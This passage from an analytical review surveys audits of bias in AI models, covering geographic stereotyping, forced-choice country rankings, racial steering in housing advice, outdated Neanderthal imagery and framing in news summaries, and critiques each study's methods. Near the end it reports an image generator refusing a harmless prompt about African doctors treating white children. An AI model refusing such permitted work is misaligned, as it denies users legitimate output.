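*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models using both this approach and the word comparison from *Marked Personas*. Self-descriptions by nonbinary characters were significantly less varied and contained more distinguishing words. Self-descriptions by Middle Eastern and Hispanic characters tended the same way, while those by men were among the most varied. The two measures overlap, because if every description of a Hispanic character mentions heritage and family, those words will raise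 both the similarity score and the number of distinguishing words.

For pictures, Mucher and colleagues took the average similarity between people within a group and subtracted the average similarity between people from different groups, which removes the effect of any style a generator gives to everyone. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the difference was 0.107 for White people's faces and 0.065 for Asian people's, so White faces were more uniform. In all three generators, darker-skinned faces resembled one another more than lighter-skinned faces did, although the embedding model may be partly responsible, as with the comparison of Black faces.

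The differences for pictures of Asian people were larger when the researchers compared whole images (0.088 for Stable Diffusion and 0.106 for Imagen) than when they compared only faces (0.065 and 0.083). Mucher and colleagues think this suggests that the sameness is more in the pictures' style than in the faces. But the two sets of scores come from different embedding models, so they may not be on the same scale.

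## How cities and countries are described

Unlike invented characters, real places have populations, climates and living conditions that governments and researchers have measured. An auditor can therefore test the accuracy of a model's factual answers about a place before examining its judgments of the people who live there.

### Ratings of places and their residents

*Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) tested how five models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini Pro, rate places on measures such as population density and infant mortality. Each prompt gave the coordinates, address and surroundings of one populated location and asked for a rating from 0.0 to 9.9, relative to all other populated places on Earth. The ratings were compared with real data using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and about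 0 when they are unrelated. The highest correlations were 0.89 for average temperature, 0.85 for infant mortality and 0.84 for population density. The remaining errors were systematic. For example, the models consistently ranked locations in Africa and India too low for population density.

The team then asked the models to rate residents on five qualities that nobody has measured: how likable, attractive, moral, intelligent and hard-working they were. An unbiased model would give every place the same rating, give random ratings or decline to answer. Instead, the ratings tended to rise with infant survival, which the team used as a sign of living conditions. The correlation reached 0.70 for intelligence. The models' ratings agreed very little on things that hardly vary between places, such as body temperature, so the rating format alone doesn't explain why their morality ratings agreed.

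A correlation shows the order of the ratings but not how far apart they are. The team's bias score includes both:

B = ρ × MAD × a²

Here ρ is the correlation with infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of prompts the model answered. A model with a correlation of 0.5 and a MAD of 1 scores 0.5 if it answers every prompt, but only 0.125 if it answers half of them. The average score over the five qualities was lowest for Llama 2 (0.09) and GPT-4 Turbo (0.10) and highest for Gemini Pro (0.54).

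GPT-4 Turbo's morality ratings of places had a correlation of only 0.10 with infant survival. The correlation rose to 0.55 when the team used the probabilities the model gave to each possible rating instead of only the most likely rating. A model can give nearly every place the same rating and still slightly favour richer places in its probabilities.

### Twenty million forced choices

In *The silicon gaze* (January 2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham turned such leanings into rankings. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, questions such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" Hidden instructions told it to reply with only the name of a place and added, "You have to pick one." The 311 questions covered subjects from bread and pizza to corruption and intelligence.

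The researchers asked each question about every pair of 197 countries. They did the same for US states, Brazilian states, US cities, UK cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. Because the model sometimes picked whichever place came first, they asked about each pair in both orders. Each question therefore took 38,612 queries for the countries (197 × 196) and 65,328 for all the places together. With 311 questions, the study made 20.3 million queries in total.

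A place gained a point for each rival it beat in both orders and lost a point for each rival that beat it in both. If the two orders gave different answers, neither place's score changed. A country's total could therefore range from −196 to 196.

According to the University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, ChatGPT tended to choose the United States, Western Europe and parts of East Asia as "better", "smarter" or "happier". Large parts of Africa, the Middle East, Asia and Latin America were much more likely to rank near the bottom. In three cities, the neighbourhoods it ranked highest for beautiful people tended to be whiter or richer.

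Kerche and colleagues propose five types of bias to explain the rankings.

| Type | Proposed cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Some places have far more text about them, especially in English | France ranks first for bread, while sub-Saharan Africa ranks low despite its own baking traditions |
| Pattern | Certain words often appear near a place's name | High-income countries rank high for intelligence, and Chad ranks last |
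| Averaging | The model reduces many sources to one familiar theme | Iran ranks first for poetry, probably because of Rumi and Hafez |
| Trope | Clichés survive because they aren't openly hateful | Costa Rica, known for the slogan "pura vida", has the best "vibes" |
| Proxy | Something countable replaces a quality that is hard to measure | The US and Israel, which have many start-ups, rank high for entrepreneurial spirit |

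These causes are the researchers' interpretation of the maps. The researchers had no access to the model's training data and left statistical comparisons with outside measures for later papers. The types also overlap, which makes them hard to test. A shortage of text can explain a low rank, as with African bread, but it can also explain a high rank when one famous theme dominates the little text available, as with Persian poetry.

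### What a forced choice measures

As in the test that sorts words between two names, a forced choice can turn a near-tie into a clear result. Kerche and colleagues set the model's temperature to 0.1 to make its answers consistent. This setting raises the ratio between two options' probabilities to the tenth power, so a 55/45 split becomes about 88/12. A country with a 55% chance of winning each comparison would score about 20 points out of 196 at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and about 150 at 0.1.

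The model gave the same answer 97% of the time when the researchers repeated a query. This consistency need not reflect a strong preference, because at a temperature of 0.1, a lean of only 60/40 would be enough to produce it. The choices could also be circular, with the model choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. The rankings are therefore counts of wins, and two countries far apart in the table may differ very little in the model's probabilities.

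About 16% of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal. These were most common for insulting questions, such as which country's people are uglier, lazier or stingier, and least common for questions about safety or political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that post-training taught the model to avoid judging people's personal qualities. The rankings for the insulting questions are therefore based on fewer clear answers, because ties and refusals were more common there. North Korea comes first in one of these rankings, for stinginess, which the researchers use as an example of a trope.

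An OpenAI spokesperson made a related objection in Axios' *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Diego* (2026), saying that forced-choice prompts and older models don't reflect typical use or current behaviour. The point about forced-choice prompts is fair, because when the researchers asked ChatGPT in the ordinary way for the best country in the world, it gave a long answer with several criteria and a list of countries. But the listed countries were all rich and mostly Western, so the preference didn't come from the forced-choice format.

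The study's claims about ChatGPT in general are less well supported. The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4o on only one question, about which country is more LGBTQ+ friendly, and found a 3% difference. This is little evidence of how the models compare on the other 310 questions. The researchers also used only English, although the language of a question can change a model's answer, for example about a disputed border.

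### Whether the bias is intrinsic

Kerche and colleagues argue that bias is "an intrinsic feature of generative AI" rather than a fault developers can correct. Rich countries have documented themselves for centuries, in books, maps, archives and now websites, and models learn from those records. More data and better fairness measures might therefore reduce the harm but wouldn't remove its cause.

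An audit of one model can't establish this for all of them. Manvi and colleagues found that models trained on similar web text differed greatly in how biased they were, which counts against the claim. The most biased model scored six times as high as the least biased. Stronger evidence against it would be a model whose underlying probabilities showed no preference for richer places, but even GPT-4 Turbo's leaned towards places with better living conditions. The most likely conclusion is that models trained on the web learn some ranking of places, but developers can do a lot about how strongly it affects the answers.

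### Stories and travel recommendations

Free descriptions are closer to what people ask for. Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024), in *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, found that 1.7% of the queries in a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations were about travel recommendations and 1.5% were about stories. They had five models, including GPT-4, generate roughly 100,000 travel recommendations and 200,000 stories about cities, towns and villages in 190 countries. A typical prompt was "Write a story of a family from [place]".

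Hardship appeared in 20% of the stories set in North America and 47% of those set in sub-Saharan Africa. About 99% of all the stories, including most of the sad ones, contained some form of joy, according to GPT-4's emotion labels.

The travel recommendations were more specific for some places than for others. Bhagat and colleagues gave an answer a high uniqueness score if it used words that were rare in answers about other places, such as "dosa" for India. Depending on the model, the scores for sub-Saharan Africa were 37% to 43% lower than those for North America. The disparities were similar in larger and smaller models.

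The researchers also counted how often each country's name appears in the Pile, a public collection of training text, which makes it possible to test part of the availability explanation. The uniqueness of travel answers was more closely related to these counts (correlations of 0.45 to 0.53) than to the country's wealth per person (0.27 to 0.39). Hardship was much more closely related to wealth (−0.38 to −0.54) than to the counts (−0.13 to −0.20). The amount of text about a country seems to affect how much local detail a model gives, while the content of that text seems to matter more for how gloomy the stories are. India, for example, is poor per person but appears often in English text, and its uniqueness scores were among the highest in every model.

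Poverty does cause hardship, so the study would have needed a baseline, such as stories by people who live in those places, to tell whether 47% is too high. In the travel results, a distinctive answer may not be useful, because Bhagat and colleagues couldn't reliably check whether the recommended sights were near the town. Travel answers about poorer countries were also slightly more varied on a simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

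### The same street from eight viewpoints

Real differences between places complicate all these comparisons. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, avoided the problem by keeping the place fixed and changing the viewpoint. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same 3,000 street photographs from around the world. Each model described every photograph once with a neutral prompt and once from the viewpoint of each of seven world regions, for 72,000 descriptions in total. In a second task, the models scored the streets for qualities such as safety, wealth and beauty.

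The team turned the descriptions into embeddings and measured how far each regional version was from the neutral one. The average distance was 0.134 for Europe and Northern America and 0.174 for the other regions. Specifying a European or North American viewpoint also changed the scores least in all three models, and specifying a sub-Saharan African one changed them most. In this sense, Europe and North America are the models' default viewpoint.

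Part of this may come from the prompts, which were all in English. The regional viewpoints are also the models' simulations of how people in a region see a street. If a model exaggerates an African viewpoint, the resulting description will be further from the neutral one, even if real residents would have agreed with the neutral one.

For 1,000 photographs of Britain and Ireland, the team compared the models' descriptions with people's descriptions from the volunteer photography project Geograph. People's descriptions were much more varied, with an average distance of 0.734 from the centre of the group, compared with about 0.4 for the models. They were also less cheerful, averaging 0.387 on a tone scale from −1 to 1, while the models averaged between 0.823 and 0.975. Asking the models for a British viewpoint brought their descriptions only slightly closer to the British texts.

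### From stereotypes to decisions and advice

In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether stereotypes about places affect choices between people. They used six models from 2026, three Chinese and three American, and all 34 provincial-level regions of China. The models first rated each region's residents from 1 to 5 on eight traits. They then chose between two candidates who differed only in region, in nine tasks covering education, work and social life.

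Regions with larger economies received higher ratings for competence (average correlation 0.81) but slightly lower ratings for warmth (−0.33). They also did better in the choices about work (0.76). In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, one region won every comparison and another lost every one. The order of the regions in the trait ratings was similar for Chinese and English prompts.

The size of these effects is harder to judge because the models again had to pick someone. The standard deviation of the regions' win rates was between 0.21 and 0.30, and a model that always followed one fixed ranking of the 34 regions would reach the maximum of about 0.30. Claude Sonnet 5 had among the widest spreads in the choices but the narrowest in the trait ratings, while GLM-5.2 showed the reverse pattern. How strongly a model stereotypes in its ratings therefore doesn't reliably predict how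 one-sided its forced choices will be. Real applicants are never identical, and the study doesn't show how much better qualified a candidate from a disfavoured region would have to be to win.

Housing searches are a more realistic test because the models could recommend any area. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models, all since superseded, to recommend five zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. The prompts described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or White, or gave no race. US law forbids estate agents from steering buyers to different areas because of their race.

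When the prompt gave only the buyer's race, at least one model in every city tended to recommend areas with more Black residents to Black buyers, and at least one tended to recommend areas with more White residents to White buyers. Outside Los Angeles, usually only one model did this for Black buyers. More models did so when the prompt also described what the buyer wanted. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directed Black buyers who wanted a family home to mostly Black zip codes on the South Side, many of which scored poorly on an index of income, employment and similar measures. They mainly directed buyers of other races who wanted the same thing to zip codes on the North Side.

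The Chicago comparison is the study's most convincing evidence, because only the buyer's race changed. The results for White buyers are weaker evidence, because a model may recommend mostly White areas to everyone. Samad and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4's recommendations for buyers whose race wasn't stated were closest to those for White buyers. The pattern varied by city. In Houston, adding the buyer's wishes reversed the steering of Black buyers towards Black areas, and Hispanic buyers were more likely to get areas with fewer Hispanic residents.

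Associations between places and groups sometimes carried over into these older models' advice. The effect varied so much with the model, the city and the wording that it is hard to predict for a current housing assistant. It is especially hard to predict for one that searches live listings, because the researchers had turned web access off.

A model can also mention a place that the user hasn't, because many products give it the user's location. In Col and Chan's *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026), a small Llama model referred to the user's country in 0.04% of answers to unrelated requests when it had no location, and in up to 31.7% when it did. Another model, asked for a metaphor about time for a user in Kiribati, wrote about the tide there. Col and Chan counted only explicit references, so the figures don't show how many were clichés.

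### Pictures of countries

In October 2023, the news site Rest of World generated 3,000 pictures with Midjourney for the best-known audit of national stereotypes in images. According to Online Journalism Awards' *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes*, the reporters combined five subjects (a person, a woman, a house, a street and a plate of food) with China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States, and made 100 pictures of each combination.

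Of the 100 pictures of "an Indian person", 99 seemed to show a man, and 92 of the people wore a turban or something similar. For the United States, 94 of the 100 people were women, while for each of the other countries most were men. *Journalists reveal major pitfalls of generative AI's stereotyped defaults* includes an extract from the article (Turk, 2023) that describes polluted, littered streets in New Delhi and Indonesian food on banana leaves. Some Indonesian meals do come on banana leaves, and many Indian men wear turbans, but a set of pictures in which 92 of 100 people wear them is far from representative of India's population.

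These results are now dated and cover only one generator. AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* points out that such studies usually looked only at Midjourney, while developers of other tools made serious efforts to produce more diverse pictures.

Later audits have used different prompts and generators. Kerche and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alsudais, which found that generated pictures too often showed people in traditional clothes, especially people from the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa. Beneduce and colleagues (2025) found that pictures of US states favoured big cities over the countryside. The most recent audit, *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Baumann, 2026), covers DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 and finds that prompt rewriting itself adds national stereotypes. National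 stereotypes have persisted since the 2023 version of Midjourney, but these audits didn't repeat Rest of World's test, so they can't show whether pictures of "an Indian person" have become more varied.

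## Outdated portrayals of the past and of living communities

Some stock portrayals were once the expert view. Scientists long described Neanderthals as slow and dim-witted. They now see Neanderthals as skilled hunters and toolmakers who treated each other's injuries, according to Princeton University's *Princeton Geneticists are Rewriting the Narrative of Neanderthals and Other Ancient Humans*. But when two researchers asked an OpenAI image generator for a day in the life of a Neanderthal, most of the pictures showed slightly stooped figures covered in hair.

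### Old knowledge and training cut-offs

A training cut-off is the date when a developer stops collecting text for a model. Without web search, the model can't describe anything that happened later. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test of knowledge about news events, xAI's model Grok-4 answered well about events from 2021 to late 2024. On later events, its accuracy dropped abruptly and it often refused to answer.

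A model can repeat outdated ideas even when its training data includes newer research, because it learns best what appears most often, and older material has had more time to spread. The training cut-off can't explain outdated AI portrayals of Neanderthals, for example, because researchers had been revising the brutish image since the 1950s.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured this lag by checking which monthly versions of 5,000 Wikipedia articles, from 2016 to 2023, each model predicted best. RedPajama, an open model, had a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, but it best predicted versions from 2019. New web crawls contain many old copies of the same pages, and the programs that remove duplicates miss copies that differ slightly.

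Medicine is a good field for studying the problem because its reviews and guidelines carry dates. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) turned 16,501 reviews of medical evidence into questions with three possible answers: supported, refuted or not enough information. Language models' average scores were lower for reviews from every year after 2016 than for those from any year before. The models' training cut-offs can't explain a decline that began then, because they were in 2023. The titles of older reviews also appeared more often than those of newer ones in the training data of one open model, OLMo 2.

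The study is less convincing about whether models give old answers in place of new ones. The accepted answer had changed for 512 questions, and on these the eight models gave the outdated answer 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing among three answers would produce the outdated one 33% of the time. OLMo 2 scored slightly better against the latest answers than against the outdated ones, despite the surplus of older reviews in its data.

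In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions about treatment guidelines that had changed. Here too, accuracy fell steadily for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cut-off. However, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one only 15%. When asked what an older guideline had recommended, all the models did much worse. The models are therefore less accurate on the most recent knowledge, but have no general bias towards old knowledge.

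Paywalls may add to the lag in scholarly subjects. For their Neanderthal study, Magnani and Clindaniel searched a large academic database but could download only 378 full articles, most of them published in 1927 or earlier and therefore out of US copyright. They assume that AI developers' training data also lean towards older articles. This is plausible but untested, and it may be wrong, because abstracts are usually free to read, many recent articles are open access, and some developers have trained on copyrighted works without permission.

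For pictures, the problem starts with human illustrators. In *The Hopes and Hazards for AI in Reconstructing Ancient Worlds*, published in Sapiens, the archaeologist Colleen Morgan describes two reviews of their work. In one, covering 550 reconstructions of human evolution, only males hunted, made tools or performed rituals. In the other, none of 231 depictions of prehistoric males showed a man touching a child, a woman or an older person. Morgan points out that well-known reconstructions stay in circulation after new evidence appears, and then enter the training data of image generators. Pictures with "Neanderthal" in the caption probably include far more cartoons and old museum displays than images a specialist has checked.

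Image generators seem to be less accurate when prompts are rare. In *Architecture inside the mirage*, Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026) had two architectural historians score pictures of building styles and elements from five generators. Pictures for common prompts were 2.7 times as accurate as those for rare ones, and on average only 42% of pictures were accurate overall.

### Assigning a date to a Neanderthal

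Magnani and Clindaniel tried to measure how old the information in a model's output seems to be in *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past* (2025). They used DALL-E 3 to make 400 pictures of a day in the life of a Neanderthal. Half of the prompts asked for a picture "based on expert knowledge of neandertal behavior". DALL-E 3 normally expands a prompt before drawing, so the researchers added an instruction not to do this to half of the prompts with that phrase and half of those without it. They also had GPT-3.5 write 200 paragraphs on the same subject, and told it in half of the prompts that it was an expert.

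For comparison, the researchers collected 2,063 abstracts of scholarly works that mention Neanderthals, published between 1923 and 2023. They used CLIP, an embedding model that handles both images and text, to turn every picture, paragraph and abstract into a list of 512 numbers. They could then calculate the distance between any output and any abstract.

To date a kind of output, they calculated its average distance from the abstracts of each year and took the 20 closest years. The estimated date is the average of those years:

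date = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y₂₀) / 20

If the closest years were 1955 to 1974, for example, the date would be about 1964.

The paragraphs were closest to the early 1960s, and the pictures to the late 1980s and early 1990s. DALL-E 3's expanded prompts, measured as texts, were closest to the early 1970s. Without a request for expertise, pictures made from the expanded prompts dated to about 1985 or 1986, slightly earlier than the 1987 date for pictures made from the original wording.

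Asking for expertise improved some details. The ordinary paragraphs described caves and hunting, and the expert ones also mentioned plant foods, open-air shelters and child-rearing. The figures in pictures from expanded expert prompts had less body hair and more accurate faces. But both groups of paragraphs still mentioned only stone, hide and wood as materials for tools and clothes, although archaeologists have also found bone tools and evidence of fibres.

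Magnani and Clindaniel also examined the most typical picture of each of the four kinds, the one closest to the average embedding. Muscular males dominated all four. The only child was a small one playing in a picture from an expert prompt. The claim that women and children are nearly absent comes from these four pictures, not from a count of all 400. The paragraphs did include families, though in one the men hunted large game while the women and older children gathered plants.

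### How much the dates mean

The latest date the method can give is about 2013, which it would assign to an output closest to the 20 most recent years, 2004 to 2023. The pictures are therefore about 25 years older than the newest possible result, not 35 years behind the present.

The method also gives a fairly old date when it has no information. It averages 20 of the roughly 80 years with abstracts, so if the distances were random, the result would usually fall near the middle of the range, in the 1970s or early 1980s. The pictures' date is slightly later than that, so it is weak evidence that they are out of date. The paragraphs' date, in the early 1960s, is more informative because it is well before the middle of the range.

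The paragraphs could still seem older than they are. Most of the abstracts are recent, so the average for an early year may be based on only a few. Averages of a few items vary more by chance, so early years are more likely to be among the 20 closest.

Genre also complicates the dating. A recent abstract may be about genomes or statistical models, while one from the early 1960s is more likely to discuss culture and nature in general terms. A museum curator's paragraph about a Neanderthal's day, written for schoolchildren now, would also be about caves, fire and food, so the method might date it to the 1960s too. The researchers could check this by dating paragraphs written by living archaeologists, but the study doesn't include this comparison.

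Even the closest abstracts may not be very similar to the paragraphs. When the researchers sorted the main group of abstracts into four themes, 82% of the ordinary paragraphs and 51% of the expert ones fitted none of the themes. This supports their conclusion that the paragraphs have little in common with scholarly writing of any period, but it makes a precise date for them less meaningful.

The better evidence that the pictures are outdated is their content. The figures' brow ridges and low skulls were too extreme for any Neanderthal, and their hairy, stooping bodies resembled drawings from the early twentieth century.

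Press accounts of these pictures can seem to contradict themselves. The Debrief's *AI Is Rewriting Human History* reports both that the pictures recall early twentieth-century stereotypes and that they match scholarship from the late 1980s and early 1990s. The older date is a judgment by eye of the bodies, while the later one comes from comparing embeddings of whole pictures, including the landscape, tools and activities, with abstracts that seldom mention body hair. The method also couldn't have dated anything to 1910, because the oldest abstracts are from 1923 and the average of any 20 different years from then on is at least 1932.

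The pictures include thatched roofs, ladders, glass vessels and metal tools, which first appeared tens of thousands of years after the Neanderthals. The stooped bodies reflect an outdated scientific view, but no past theory gave Neanderthals these objects. Newer scholarship in the training data might therefore correct the posture but is less likely to remove the objects.

### Periods that look like their surviving pictures

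Anachronisms also appear in pictures of more recent periods. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) combined 100 ordinary activities, such as listening to music, with ten periods from the seventeenth century to the present. Three open image generators each made ten pictures of every combination, 30,000 in total. Some people pictured in the eighteenth century wore headphones, and one pictured in the 1950s had a smartphone. Most captioned pictures of people listening to music are presumably modern, so the generators add modern equipment when asked to show that activity.

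The visual style, by contrast, resembled that of images surviving from each period, although the prompts didn't specify a style. For the seventeenth century, 93% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion XL looked like engravings, while 86% to 88% from the other two generators looked like paintings. For the 1910s, 73% to 82% looked like monochrome photographs.

Showing the seventeenth century in the style of a painting or engraving isn't an error, and some users would want it, but the default is hard to change. When asked for photorealism, Stable Diffusion XL still produced engravings for 83% of its seventeenth-century images, down from 93% without that request.

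### Newer models and web search

OpenAI has since replaced both models in the Neanderthal study, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with their successors. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026), the new model's thinking mode can search the live web before it generates an image. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro can do this too, and that only paying ChatGPT users got the extended results at launch.

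The medical studies suggest that search doesn't solve the problem of models lacking recent knowledge. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two sets of research tools that could search the literature. Accuracy on current guidelines changed by −3 to +6 percentage points. In one failure, the model found both the right guideline and other pages, and the researchers attribute the error to the conflict between them.

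In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave models the old recommendation and the text of the new guideline, so the models didn't need to search. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14 models, recognised the change in 98% of its answers but applied it completely in only 78%. Most of the incomplete answers probably weren't out of date, since 92% of all its answers were clinically correct. In a small model that the team examined more closely, about 6% of answers kept outdated advice, while 41% did not fully apply the revision. Missing conditions and details were common faults.

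Searching for current information about Neanderthals may be harder than searching for a current guideline, because no official body publishes an up-to-date version and many of the pages and pictures that turn up will be old. It would be easy to test the new image generators on this subject, since Magnani and Clindaniel published their prompts and code.

### Living people in old pictures

An outdated portrayal of an extinct species mainly misinforms the viewer, but one of a living community can also suggest that its members belong to the past.

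In May 2024, Leaver and Srdarov of Curtin University in Australia entered 55 short prompts into five image generators and collected about 700 pictures. *'Australiana' images made by AI are racist and full of tired cliches* describes the results. For "an Australian's house", Meta's generator produced a brick house with a lawn and a swimming pool. For "an Aboriginal Australian's house", it produced a grass-roofed hut on red earth with a fire pit in front. All five tools showed similar contrasts. The book chapter on the study, *Generative Imaginaries of Australia*, calls generative AI a "cultural time machine".

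Leaver and Srdarov repeated the two house prompts in August 2025, days after the release of GPT-5, and ChatGPT again produced a suburban brick house and a hut in the outback. One picture per prompt can't show how often this happens, but chance is unlikely to explain the match with the earlier results. Most Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people live in cities and regional towns. Some of their ancestors lived in grass-covered shelters, so the hut is more an outdated image of a home than an invented one.

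Other pictures of Indigenous Australians were never accurate. McMullan and Stasiuk (2025), in *How AI images are ‘flattening’ Indigenous cultures*, cite a National Indigenous Times report about AI-generated pictures on Adobe's stock image site. The pictures were labelled "Indigenous Australians", but the people in them did not resemble Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander people.

Image generators can dress people in old costumes even in scenes where they would be absurd. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion to generate 25 pictures per prompt of people from 16 countries doing everyday things. Some Egyptians wore the nemes, the striped headcloth of the pharaohs, while cooking or sitting on a plane. The nemes was royal dress, so showing ordinary Egyptians in it would be wrong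 even in a picture of ancient Egypt. Indigenous Americans wore feathered headgear at work and at home, even when the prompt asked for caps.

To measure this persistence, the team compared pictures of a "person from" each country with pictures of a person from that country doing something, such as hiking. A similarity score near 1 means adding the activity changed the pictures little. The average was 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia, and 0.74 for 13 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Papua New Guinea had the highest score, 0.88, because the people in its pictures were usually shirtless and wore face paint whatever they were doing. The scores cover whole pictures, so repeated backgrounds could also raise them, but the team inspected the pictures and saw that the same clothes recurred.

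The pattern persists in newer generators. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) used DALL-E 3 and Google's more recent Gemini 3 Pro Preview to generate pictures of people of 206 nationalities cooking, jogging, playing football, drinking coffee and working on a laptop. People wore traditional clothes in 28.4% of the 2,060 pictures, including some of the pictures of jogging and football. That figure combines the two generators, so it doesn't show whether the newer one did better. Traditional clothes aren't necessarily outdated. For example, many people in Sudan wear white robes today.

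### Charity pictures of poverty

In 2025, global health workers raised concerns about AI-generated pictures of extreme poverty. Down (2025), in the Guardian article *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies*, reported that such pictures were flooding stock photo sites and that leading health charities were increasingly using them because of concerns about cost and the consent of real people. Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025), in *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*, a comment in The Lancet Global Health, call such images "poverty porn 2.0".

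Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, collected more than 100 AI-generated pictures from campaigns against hunger and sexual violence. The website DESIblitz describes some of them, including children huddled in muddy water and an African girl in a wedding dress with a tear on her cheek. Alenichev says the pictures copy familiar conventions, such as cracked earth and children with empty plates.

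Hunger and child marriage still exist, but the convention of showing Africans mainly as helpless victims is old, and many people in the aid sector now reject it. Health Action International's *Poverty porn and AI* criticises the campaigns for returning to the damaging narratives of the past. The group also says that far from all global health organisations have done this, and a collection of examples can't show how common the practice is.

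These pictures are also weaker evidence about the models than an audit would be, because a campaigner chose the prompt and then selected the picture. A prompt for a starving child on dry ground will produce one. Alenichev's own tests are more informative about the generators. According to the blog post *Artificial intelligence, real racism*, he asked for Black African doctors helping poor and sick white children, and the system refused. A more complex prompt eventually produced the scene, but over further versions the doctor became white and the children became Black. Because the system did draw the scene once, though it couldn't keep to it, the post's conclusion that it can't imagine the roles reversed is too strong.

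## How summaries change the emphasis of a news story

News summaries allow a cleaner test of framing bias than descriptions of Neanderthals or cities, for which auditors have to decide for themselves what a fair description would contain. The article contains everything the model needs, so an auditor can compare it with the summary and see which facts the model kept, dropped or moved to the front, and which words it added. Rickman's comparison of care summaries for men and women also relied on a fixed source.

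Every summary emphasises some parts of a story over others. A one-sentence summary of a 400-word article omits nearly all of it and has to put something first. Researchers therefore look for emphasis that differs from the article's, or from that of a human-written summary of the same article.

### A "growing scandal" over donkey meat

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, give the example of a BBC article about meat in South Africa. The human summary reported a study's finding that burgers and sausages on sale there contained donkey, water buffalo and goat. One system wrote instead that a "growing scandal" had hit the country over meat products "that contain animals". This could be true, but it presents a finding as a growing scandal and omits the study. It also leaves out which animals were found, so readers can't tell what was unusual about the meat.

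The example comes from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence human summaries. Pastorino and Moosavi gathered 15,499 summaries of XSum articles by 27 systems, from small models such as BART and T5 to GPT-4 and Claude. Three LLM judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 nano) labelled each summary "framed" or "not framed" by majority vote. A summary that just conveyed the main event counted as "not framed".

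To check the jury's labels, an expert in framing analysis labelled 320 of the summaries and consulted a second expert when unsure. Agreement between the experts and the jury, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.616. The experts judged 77.8% of the summaries the jury had labelled "framed" to be framed, and 16.3% of those it had labelled "not framed".

Pastorino and Moosavi used these two percentages as weights. The calibrated framing rate for a set of summaries S is

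FR(S) = (1/|S|) Σ w_s, where w_s = 0.778 if the jury's label is "framed" and 0.163 if it is "not framed"

If the jury labels 60 of 100 summaries as framed, the rate is (60 × 0.778 + 40 × 0.163) / 100, or about 53%.

### What the calibration can and can't correct

The weights limit the calibrated rate to between 16.3%, when the jury labels none of a system's summaries framed, and 77.8%, when it labels all of them framed. Even a system whose summaries are all neutral can't score below 16.3%. The weights also shrink differences, because 10 more points in the jury's count add only about 6 points to the calibrated rate.

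Another problem is that the right weights depend on how common framing is. Suppose a jury catches 80% of framed summaries and wrongly flags 20% of the others. In a pool where half of the summaries are framed, 80% of the flagged summaries and 20% of the rest are framed, so flagged summaries get a weight of 0.8 and the rest get 0.2. But if a system frames only 10% of its summaries, the jury flags 26% of them (8% correctly and 18% wrongly), and the weighted estimate is 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.2, or about 36%. For a system that frames 90%, the estimate is 64%. The two systems are still in the right order, but the gap between them shrinks from 80 percentage points to 29.

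An auditor can avoid this if they know how often the jury catches framing and how often it raises a false alarm. They subtract the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then divide by the difference between the two rates. This gives (0.26 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.1, which is correct.

Even this works only if the jury makes the same errors on every system. Pastorino and Moosavi had 320 expert labels for 27 systems, or about 12 each, which is too few to test that. All three judges were OpenAI models, as were some of the systems they judged, so uneven errors are a real possibility. If the errors were roughly even, the ranking of the systems is more reliable than the percentages, and the true differences are probably larger than the reported ones.

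### Politics, health and the effect of fine-tuning

The human summaries had a calibrated framing rate of about 53% for political news, the highest of the six topics, and 31% for health and science, the lowest. Nearly all the large models exceeded the human rate for politics, and many also exceeded it for health and science. Small models often scored below the human rate, partly because they wrote badly, and a garbled sentence may not convey any interpretation. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the difference between large and small models, since larger versions within the same family tended to frame slightly less.

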